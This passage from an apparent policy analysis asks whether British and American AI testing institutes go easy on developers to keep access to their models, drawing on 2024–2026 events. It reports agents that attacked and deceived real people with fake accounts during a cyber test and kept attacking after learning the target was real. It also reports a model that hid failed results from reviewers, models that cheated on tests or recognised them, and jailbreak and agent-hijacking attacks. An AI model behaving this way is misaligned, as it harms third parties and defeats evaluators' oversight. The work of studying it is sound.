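Fragile access would lead the institute to accommodate developers only if publishing a finding made a refusal more likely. None of the known British episodes shows this. Companies cited the burden of many testers in 2024, Google DeepMind treated an early release as an experiment in 2025, and the White House wanted to go first in 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because a tester that avoided publishing anything likely to provoke a refusal would leave the same record.

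Faisal reports that the institute's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November, found the model hiding failed results from reviewers. The institute reported this only weeks after the hold, though OpenAI would presumably have preferred a different result. This is a small piece of evidence that the scare did not make the institute go easy on American developers once they were free to share models again.

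## How the US institute's mission changed, 2024 to 2026

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his department published a new list of the center's tasks. A year later the White House and the security agencies began to intervene directly in the release of new models, and by then developers needed the government's goodwill at least as much as it needed theirs.

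### The two mission statements

The institute set out its original mission in its strategic vision of May 2024. In a release that month, the Department of Commerce summarised the vision in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The department argued that safety fosters innovation, and said it wanted to work with partners abroad so that societies that uphold human rights would write the rules for AI.

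The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) sets out the new mission. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name.

| Function | May 2024 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | Test advanced models before release | Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations | Kept |
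| Risks to look for | "Potential and emerging risks" | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidance | Research towards safety guidelines | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, with security in place of safety |
| Contact with industry | Agreements with individual developers | "Industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research | More prominent |
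| Adversaries' AI | Not a main aim | Look for backdoors and foreign influence, and assess international competition | Added |
| Other governments | Work with partners on shared rules | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of AI standards | Largely reversed |

The institute kept its most concrete job, testing models. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as the core mission continuing under a new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

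The narrower wording on risks could still matter a lot. Testers can show that a model helps with a cyber-attack by having it carry one out on a practice network. Showing that a future model might escape human control would be much harder, although governments had named that danger at Bletchley. The old phrase, "potential and emerging risks", clearly covered it, and the new one doesn't rule it out, because the department gave its three risks only as examples.

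President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had already made the institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing, the role that looks like the clearest sign of a turn towards the companies. The new statement gave the role more prominence and described its purpose as "harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI.

The larger change since 2024 is the center's new task of resisting foreign regulation. An office that argues abroad against strict rules for American models has an interest in those models looking safe. If the center found a serious flaw in one of them, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify stricter rules, and the center's testing would have undermined its diplomacy.

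Lutnick also said that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory. It also described the institute poorly, because the institute had no power to limit anyone.

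### Who rewrote the mission

The department attributed the reform to "the direction of President Trump". The timing supports this, since the announcement came less than five months after Trump took office. The timing fits poorly with the idea that the mission changed because the institute depended on developers for access to their models. The institute had signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic only nine months earlier, which left little time for its staff to adapt the mission to what those companies wanted.

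At least one developer asked for part of the change. In its March 2025 advice on the administration's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested that the government might reimagine the safety institute and give companies a single point of contact with the federal government. The June statement includes something similar, but the Biden memorandum did too, which makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI's advice made a difference.

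The wider industry had not opposed the original institute. SIIA, a trade association for software companies, applauded the 2024 vision and called the institute a cornerstone for advancing the science of AI safety. MacKenzie wrote that the institute's continuation in 2025 reflected support from industry groups and lawmakers of both parties. Companies may have helped to save the institute. They may have wanted good tests, or hoped that a voluntary tester would make a compulsory one seem unnecessary, as Richard Olney had hoped of the railroad commission.

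This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. The companies gained from the new mission, and one had asked for something like it, but there is no good evidence that their efforts caused an appreciable part of the change.

Britain's Labour government had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name four months earlier. This complicates the account a little, because dependence on developers for access predicts similar changes under different parties. But the British change was small and was probably in part a response to the new administration in Washington, so the two cases are not independent.

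The change counts as mission conversion in the broad sense, because the same body, inside the same parent agency, received a partly different purpose. In a stricter sense, it is closer to what Mahoney and Thelen call displacement, because Lutnick openly replaced the institute's published aims instead of reinterpreting them. The institute had no statute, so a press release was enough to make the change. The change was sudden and public, whereas the theory of access dependence predicts a slow one that the testers themselves might barely notice.

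### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unusually strong hacking abilities. The administration responded with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June. It told agencies to design a voluntary review with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
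2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing falls into that group.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and they get the model early.

The order adds that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

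CAISI does not appear in the order. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that the secretary's consulting role was a late addition. A year after CAISI became industry's main point of contact, the government built its most important testing scheme mostly around other agencies. This kind of layering can narrow a tester's role without changing its mission statement.

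Industry pressure is easier to see here than in 2025. BGR reports that an earlier draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14. They got most of what they wanted. Trump had planned to sign on 21 May but postponed. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, cites reports that he did so after calls from the former AI czar David Sacks and technology executives. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump himself cited concern that the policy could weaken America's technological edge.

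UK AISI's most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks, so it might fit into 30 days but would probably not fit into 14. Still, the companies took their case to the president without having to threaten to withhold a model, and no tester had to give way.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a stronger tool than voluntary review. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Brennan Center (2026) described it as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit about these events, states that public access to both models ended worldwide within ninety minutes. The government had never used this export-control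 authority on an AI model before.

Two weeks later the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the directive.

The administration cited national security as the reason for the directive. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had frightened officials much, and saw the directive as the latest move in their feud with Anthropic over the military use of its models. If that is right, a developer could lose a model because of its politics, regardless of test results. It is unclear whether CAISI's tests played any part in the decision.

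The government also approached OpenAI in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The source also said that Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

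OpenAI agreed, and began with a limited preview on 26 June. According to the intelligence company Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

### The framework nobody outside has read

The White House completed the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline and met technology companies three days later to discuss it, but did not publish the text. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, relays an Axios report that the framework covers only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Models that anyone can download are exempt, probably to help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

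The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall an open one after thousands of people have copied it. Early testing is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, made a different complaint in the same story. He said the country had no predictable legal process for evaluating frontier models, and that a voluntary framework for closed ones "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

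Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, asked four federal bodies on 7 August for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis. It sued them on 1 September. An earlier batch of records was almost entirely redacted, and the two sides then reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

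Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of 30 October and the index that came with it. The government withheld all 60 pages it had found. They include:

- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a draft order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI developers, sent between June and September, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model

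The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and used an exemption that covers classified information. In early August, however, an unnamed White House official had defended the decision not to publish the framework by saying that the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. That suggested the framework was unclassified at the time. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

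### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner lists what the public still did not know about it, including which models it covers, who has seen the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner had argued for the label in more detail in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argued there that no single step created a licence, but the government now decided what standards a model must meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. In Conner's account, the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every later developer.

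*What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, reached the same conclusion as liberal critics.

After CNBC reported in July that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early partners, a White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary, which would leave the decision to the companies. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* described the gap between this position and actual practice as the real story.

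If the index describes the 28 withheld messages correctly, the government was clearing partners for early access in writing, as CNBC's sources had said. The official's statement could still be literally true, because clearing an early partner is different from approving a public launch, and the June order did provide for choosing partners together. That statement is harder to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 episode, in which OpenAI held back a planned launch until the government was satisfied.

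A real licensing law would also give developers protections they lack here, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Clearer rules seem to appeal to some in the industry. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the proposed vetting system had left some in the industry yearning for the kind of regulation Biden had favoured.

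### How the dependence reversed

Access dependence exists because developers control something the tester needs. After June 2026, the government controlled developers' freedom to sell their newest models, which they needed even more than the tester needed access. This closely fits Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for dependence, since developers can't do without that freedom, officials have wide discretion over it, and no one else can grant it.

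A background threat like this can work even if it is not very likely to be carried out. Suppose a new model earns its developer $20 million a day, and a government review delays the launch by five days because most of the 30 days overlap with the company's own preparations. Cooperating then costs $100 million. A developer that refuses might face a suspension as long as Anthropic's, which lasted 18 days. That would cost $360 million in sales, and if customers worth another $640 million left for good, the total would be $1 billion. Cooperating is therefore cheaper if the chance of a suspension exceeds 10%. Apart from the 18 days, these numbers are invented, but they show why a developer might accept a "voluntary" review that it dislikes. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a legal analysis on Mondaq, similarly warned that the risk of national security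 scrutiny and reputational damage could make the scheme close to mandatory.

OpenAI's behaviour is only partial evidence of this effect. The company accepted a limited launch two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, and it had very likely taken notice. But a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before that directive, so it might have agreed to some limits anyway.

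The reversal allows a rough check on the theory. In the publication model, a tester publishes more when it is less likely to lose access for doing so. A developer that needs the government's permission to launch can hardly cut off the government's testers, so CAISI's risk of losing access should have fallen sharply. If fear of developers had been keeping the center from publishing, it should have published more in the second half of 2026. Instead, the Associated Press reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. This suggests that its political superiors, or its lack of staff and a permanent leader, are a likelier cause than the companies.

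The check is not conclusive, because ministers and the White House hold the new power rather than the testers. A developer on good terms with senior officials could still treat the center badly at little risk, and the center could not retaliate by itself.

The threat may even make honest testing harder. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick told the center to collaborate with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which later acted against Anthropic. A developer that shows the center a dangerous ability may now worry that the bureau will hear of it and restrict the model. It has good reason to provide the model, since refusing looks bad, but also to volunteer as little as possible about it. Under a purely voluntary system, the developer could at least expect to keep the right to sell its model after disclosing such an ability.

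Companies can also gain from this arrangement. In Just Security in June, J. Benton Heath suggested asking how the order would empower industry and the White House together, rather than how it would restrict industry. A developer inside the scheme learns rules that its competitors have never seen and helps decide which organisations get new models first. It can also tell customers that the government has examined its model. Developers could therefore become dependent on the government and still become its partners.

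### What outsiders can infer from a secret review

When the government clears a model after a review, customers and legislators will probably conclude that the model is reasonably safe. How much they should trust that conclusion depends on how demanding the review was, which they have no way of knowing.

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious flaw. A demanding review catches 80% of flawed models and has them fixed or stopped, while an easy one catches 10%. Neither delays sound models. Among models that pass without fixes, about 2% are flawed after the demanding review and about 9% after the easy one, which is hardly better than no review. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of review are equally likely will estimate about 6%, and so will trust the model too much if the review was easy and too little if it was demanding.

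Secrecy therefore lets an easy review earn as much public trust as a demanding one. It also removes one of the rewards for being strict, because stricter testers gain no extra trust. The same problem arises in Lizzeri's account of certifiers, where customers learn only that a product has passed. Here the public may not learn even that, since it does not know which models the framework covers.

With GPT-5.6, for example, outsiders could not tell how the government used the 12 days between the model's preview and its approval. The government might have found dangerous weaknesses and made OpenAI fix them, run a few quick checks, or spent most of the time getting signatures from different departments. Outsiders would have seen the same two announcements in each case. They would also be unable to tell if a tester had softened a finding, or if officials had imposed a ban to punish a company they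 disliked.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well on it, and attackers might learn which abilities the government fears most. With a list of trusted partners, hackers would know where to find a powerful model before its release. The government also said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists.

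Those reasons do not cover everything the government withheld. Protect Democracy says it is asking only for the procedure and the terms, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The nonprofit also contrasts the government's silence with the response to the July attack on Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published detailed accounts of how the models had behaved and why the safeguards had failed. Other developers could use those accounts, but they could not find out whether the government checks for the same kind of failure in its own review.

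The government could publish how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took, which agencies took part, and how often a developer had to change a model before launch, all without revealing any test questions. If, after a year of reviews, no developer had had to change a model, the public would have reason to suspect that the reviews were easy.

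## What the bodies have published about the companies that cooperate with them

UK AISI and the US institute have published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic and OpenAI, and named both companies. These reports are evidence against the idea that testers accommodate developers to keep their access, since testers who did so should publish gentle or late reports, or none. The evidence is weaker than it might seem, because outsiders never see the findings that testers leave out.

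### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes published their first joint report on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model it covered, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model's release. For both reports, the testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared them with those of older models. They called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

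The Anthropic report also described tests of the model's safeguards against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer something it should refuse. Jailbreaks that were already public got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. The comparison was accurate, and it also made the finding less embarrassing for Anthropic.

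The o1 report had no section on safeguards. OpenAI might have objected to one, or the testers might have run out of time. An outsider couldn't tell which without knowing what the testers had planned to cover.

In January 2025 the US institute published a blunter result about the same Claude model, from a study of agent hijacking. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the institute's best new one 81%. The institute presented this as a lesson in how to test agents, not as a criticism of Anthropic, but readers could tell that the model was Anthropic's.

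In May 2024, UK AISI was still withholding the names of the models it tested. It has since become more open about individual companies while its access was improving, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

### Flaws that the companies fixed

In September 2025 the institutes and the companies described a year of closer work on safeguards. Whittaker summarises the main results:

- CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. In some conditions an attacker could have taken over a session and impersonated the user, and the center's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.
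- UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards that were meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from giving dangerous biological help.
- Both institutes attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic changed the filters' architecture as a result.

Telling the developer about a vulnerability before publishing it is normal practice in computer security. If CAISI had published its attack on the day it worked, criminals could have used it against ChatGPT's customers. The delay is therefore not a sign that CAISI was accommodating OpenAI.

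Selective publication is a more serious problem. The company and the tester both look good when they describe a flaw that engineers fixed in a day, but a flaw that nobody can fix is embarrassing for the company and dangerous for the tester to describe. If testers found 20 flaws and published only the 14 that the company fixed, every sentence would be true, but readers would still think the model was safer than it was. Outsiders need to know how many flaws the testers found and how many remain open.

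Even a developer's own document can contain an adverse finding from a government tester. In August 2025, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5 (the safety document a developer publishes with a new model) that one of UK AISI's jailbreaks evaded every layer of protection and that the company was still patching the flaw.

This work is another example of the help both institutes openly offer. It is weak evidence for the second link, because the companies in these cases wanted private warning and time for repairs, most of which a responsible tester would have given them anyway.

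### The July 2026 incident

The strongest apparent counterexample to the claim is a UK AISI cyber test in July 2026, in which AI agents attacked and deceived real people on the open internet while trying to complete their task. The institute discovered this on 28 July and published an account a week later. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

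| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It named both companies within days. It had made the finding through privileged access, as the developers let it switch off filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. If the institute had been afraid of losing that access, it would have had good reason to wait or to leave out the names.

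The report is still a poor test of how UK AISI treats an ordinary adverse finding, because the institute was also accounting for its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some of the tasks also contained errors. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions in ten of the Mythos 5 runs prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution.

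The institute could hardly have kept the incident secret either. The agents had contacted strangers and broken the rules of GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, so the institute had to warn GitHub and the people affected, any of whom could have told a journalist. In the publication model, a finding this serious would have exceeded almost any threshold for publishing, so its publication cannot show whether the institute withholds less serious findings.

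The report may also have damaged the companies less than one would expect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the company had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, five days before the institute's report. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators even suspected the incidents were a stunt to show how powerful the new models were. The institute's main caveats were that the public could not buy the models in this configuration and that nothing clearly suggested similar behaviour outside testing. These caveats protected the developers as well as the institute.

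Less dramatic publications are a better guide to routine conduct. Earlier in July, UK AISI had published a post on models that cheat in its cyber tests, warning that more capable models might hide their cheating better. It has also published favourable results alongside reasons to doubt them, though a company could still quote only the results. It found no misaligned sabotage of research by three Anthropic models, but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success. In a later study, it reported that neither Anthropic's Mythos Preview nor its Opus 4.7 had spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but warned that every model it tested could tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

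### Why did the newer models behave better?

UK AISI and Anthropic each published a longer investigation of the incident on 23 October. In the institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour was a one-off. They placed eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a clearly defined target, and recorded how often a model attacked someone unconnected with the task. None of the actions reached the real internet.

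Mythos 5 reached the most serious stage in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, reached it in 0.3%.

The researchers also edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to continue the original task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When they asked the model directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in a kind of motivated reasoning, adopting whatever conclusion would let it finish the task.

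These findings were unflattering to Anthropic, but the fall from 60% to 0.3% was potentially very good news for the company. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggested better alignment training might have contributed to it. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI wrote that they could not confidently credit the improvement to alignment. The newer Anthropic models raised the possibility that their behaviour was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and they might have behaved well only because they recognised the test.

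A rough calculation suggests that both explanations may be partly right. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, but attacked in 60% of the runs it thought were real, the same rate as its predecessor. To reach an overall rate of 0.3%, it would have had to recognise 99.5% of the tests. That is possible, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down, but 99.5% is a very high rate. If training had also cut the attack rate in runs it thought were real to 6%, it would have needed to recognise 95%.

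The institute could therefore have interpreted the data more generously, but it chose not to. This is some evidence of independence, because a tester anxious to please could easily have stressed the two-hundredfold fall and put the doubts in an appendix.

The disagreement was mild, however. Anthropic said training may have helped, and the institute said it could not be sure, so both statements can be true. Anthropic had also published a less flattering figure. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, a company assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with the earlier model. The simulations differed from the institute's, but Anthropic had little reason to resent the institute's caution after publishing that figure.

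The investigation also shows how closely a tester can work with a company and still criticise it. The two teams shared and discussed findings, and agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the unredacted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the institute's report as independent. The institute reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic knew beforehand what the institute would report and could publish its own account on the same day.

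UK AISI also arranged for METR to review the incident. The review should help establish whether the institute has been candid about its own errors, but it is a less complete check on how the institute treated Anthropic, because METR, like the institute, depends on Anthropic for access.

### Did publication cost the institute its access?

The incident report came out on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The timing is consistent with punishment for the report, but also with at least two other explanations. The US government may have wanted the model kept in the US, and Anthropic may have been worried about safety. On 31 August Anthropic accepted that failures in its security and in the model's behaviour had contributed to the recent incidents, and eWeek reports that it paused some external cyber evaluations. Its models had just attacked third parties during external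 tests, which would be a good reason not to rush a stronger model into another one.

In that case, the incident would have reduced the institute's access whether or not the institute had published anything. Showing retaliation would require evidence that Anthropic would have supplied the model if the institute had not published. A message from the company linking the reduced access to publication would be enough, as would a pattern in which testers lost access after critical reports but kept it after equally serious incidents they did not publicise.

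Later events make lasting retaliation unlikely. Mythos 5.1 was among the eight models in the October investigation, and the researchers could read its full reasoning and run it with the cyber filters off. So Anthropic had allowed deep access to the model within eight weeks of withholding it. The institute could still have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its August report had hurt its access, and readers could not learn that from public documents.

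### How CAISI treats Chinese and American models

CAISI can test models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without an agreement because anyone can download them. If access makes CAISI gentler, it should be harsher about companies that cannot withdraw access. A rough comparison is possible because CAISI reported on DeepSeek in the same month it described its safeguard work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

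| September 2025 | DeepSeek | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare Chinese models with American ones | Find flaws so that the companies could fix them |
| Access | Downloaded models | Voluntary access |
| Tone | A warning about relying on foreign AI | An account of successful collaboration |
| Disclosure | Results on 19 benchmarks, including failure rates | Selected flaws and repairs |

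The center's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) covered performance, cost, security and censorship. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were 12 times as likely as those running on the American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that American AI "dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted.

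No minister issued a warning about ChatGPT Agent, although the center took over its sessions about half the time. That rate is not comparable with the DeepSeek figures, because skilled testers built the attack for one product, whereas the DeepSeek figures came from standard tests on several models. But a press office could easily have made the ChatGPT result sound alarming.

Dependence on access could explain the contrast, but so could other factors. OpenAI could fix its product before the flaw became public, while DeepSeek could not fix copies that people had already downloaded, so the center had less reason to delay publication. DeepSeek is also a rival from a country that the administration regards as an adversary. Two months earlier, the administration had directed the center in its AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Officials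 under those orders would probably have written much the same report if OpenAI and Anthropic had offered no access.

A cleaner comparison would keep nationality the same and vary only whether the institute needed the developer's permission. The January 2025 hijacking study comes closest. It reported an 81% success rate for attacks on a model from Anthropic, an American partner, and the institute needed no special access because the model was already on sale to the public. This suggests the institute was willing to publish bad news about a company whose next model it wanted to test. However, it published the study under its old mission, three days before President Trump took office.

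CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download, for the DeepSeek report, but used it as a baseline for the Chinese models. If CAISI published a full critical evaluation of an open American model, comparing its tone with that of the DeepSeek report would show how much nationality matters. Comparing it with a report on a closed American model would show how much access matters. For now, the DeepSeek contrast supports the political explanation at least as well as the theory of access dependence.

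### METR and the redacted report

METR tests the same companies on voluntary terms but does not answer to ministers, so its record helps distinguish dependence on developers from dependence on government. It also states in its reports what the developer was allowed to remove.

METR's review of 20 October 2026 had the most restrictive terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. They tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made small wording changes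 after the company commented but kept its conclusions.

Anthropic had meanwhile improved METR's access. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic could not veto their risk analysis, though it could remove confidential information.

Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

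The October review was published in full, although Anthropic could have blocked it. The November assessment, which Anthropic could not block, was published without most of its best evidence. A likely reason is that the October review was fairly light and based on a single document, while the November team had seen much more secret material. Deeper access can improve a tester's conclusions while making them harder for others to check. A government institute that gains more access should expect the same trade-off.

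METR still published unwelcome conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

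The missing evidence matters more because experts could reasonably disagree about it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued in September that outside verification may be premature when the science of AI risk has no settled methods, and that society cannot develop safety standards from judgments it cannot examine. When an auditor checks a company's cash against its bank statements, readers can mostly trust the result without seeing the statements. But two good evaluators of AI risk might reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so readers need to see the evidence as well as the conclusion.

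Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would provide neither the report nor the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) argued in a reply the same day that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public, but not from a parliamentary committee willing to read it in confidence. The committee asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

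METR does not seem to have lost access over its criticism in May or October. A government institute may find it harder to be so blunt, because its ministers may want something else from the developer. But both institutes could easily copy METR's practice of stating what a company could redact and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Readers would then have a much better idea of how to interpret a government report.

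### What a government test does for a developer

The third link also includes approval, and developers do mention government tests when they present new models. When Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that UK AISI had tested the model before release but did not say what the tests had found. In October, it announced that the British and American institutes had both tested the upgraded version. Their joint report came out four weeks later. Until then, a hospital choosing a model could learn that two governments had tested this one, but not that the testers had got round its safeguards in most of their attempts.

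Nobody had lied, and the institutes had not asked Anthropic to advertise them. The institutes could have prevented the problem by publishing on the day of release, even if only a page listing what they had tested and what remained uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card was more informative because it mentioned the institute's testing and also described a specific failure. Whether a citation legitimates a model therefore depends a good deal on whether the developer includes the results.

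White used the relationship more politically in a letter to the Commons committee. After refusing to hand over the redacted evidence, White wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its partnership with the UK government, including its work with the institute on the safety and security of its models. This may just be a polite ending, but it also reminded a critic in Parliament that a public body already works with the company. The committee could not learn from the institute's work what was in METR's report.

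It is much less clear whether such references make people trust a model. No published survey experiment appears to have tested this for UK AISI or CAISI. The nearest evidence is from *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which surveyed 302 people and found that labels could significantly increase their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But a label is an explicit mark of approval, which both institutes avoid giving. A sentence in a long system card probably has less effect on the public, though it may have more on a specialist buyer who knows what the institutes are.

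An inexpensive experiment could settle part of the question. Researchers could show three groups of buyers a launch announcement for a model with weak safeguards. The first group's version would not mention government testing, the second's would say that UK AISI had tested the model, and the third's would say so and include the results. If the second group trusted the model more than the first did, and the third trusted it less, buyers would be treating the mention of a test as approval that the findings did not support.

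## Case histories of agencies that relied on those they oversaw

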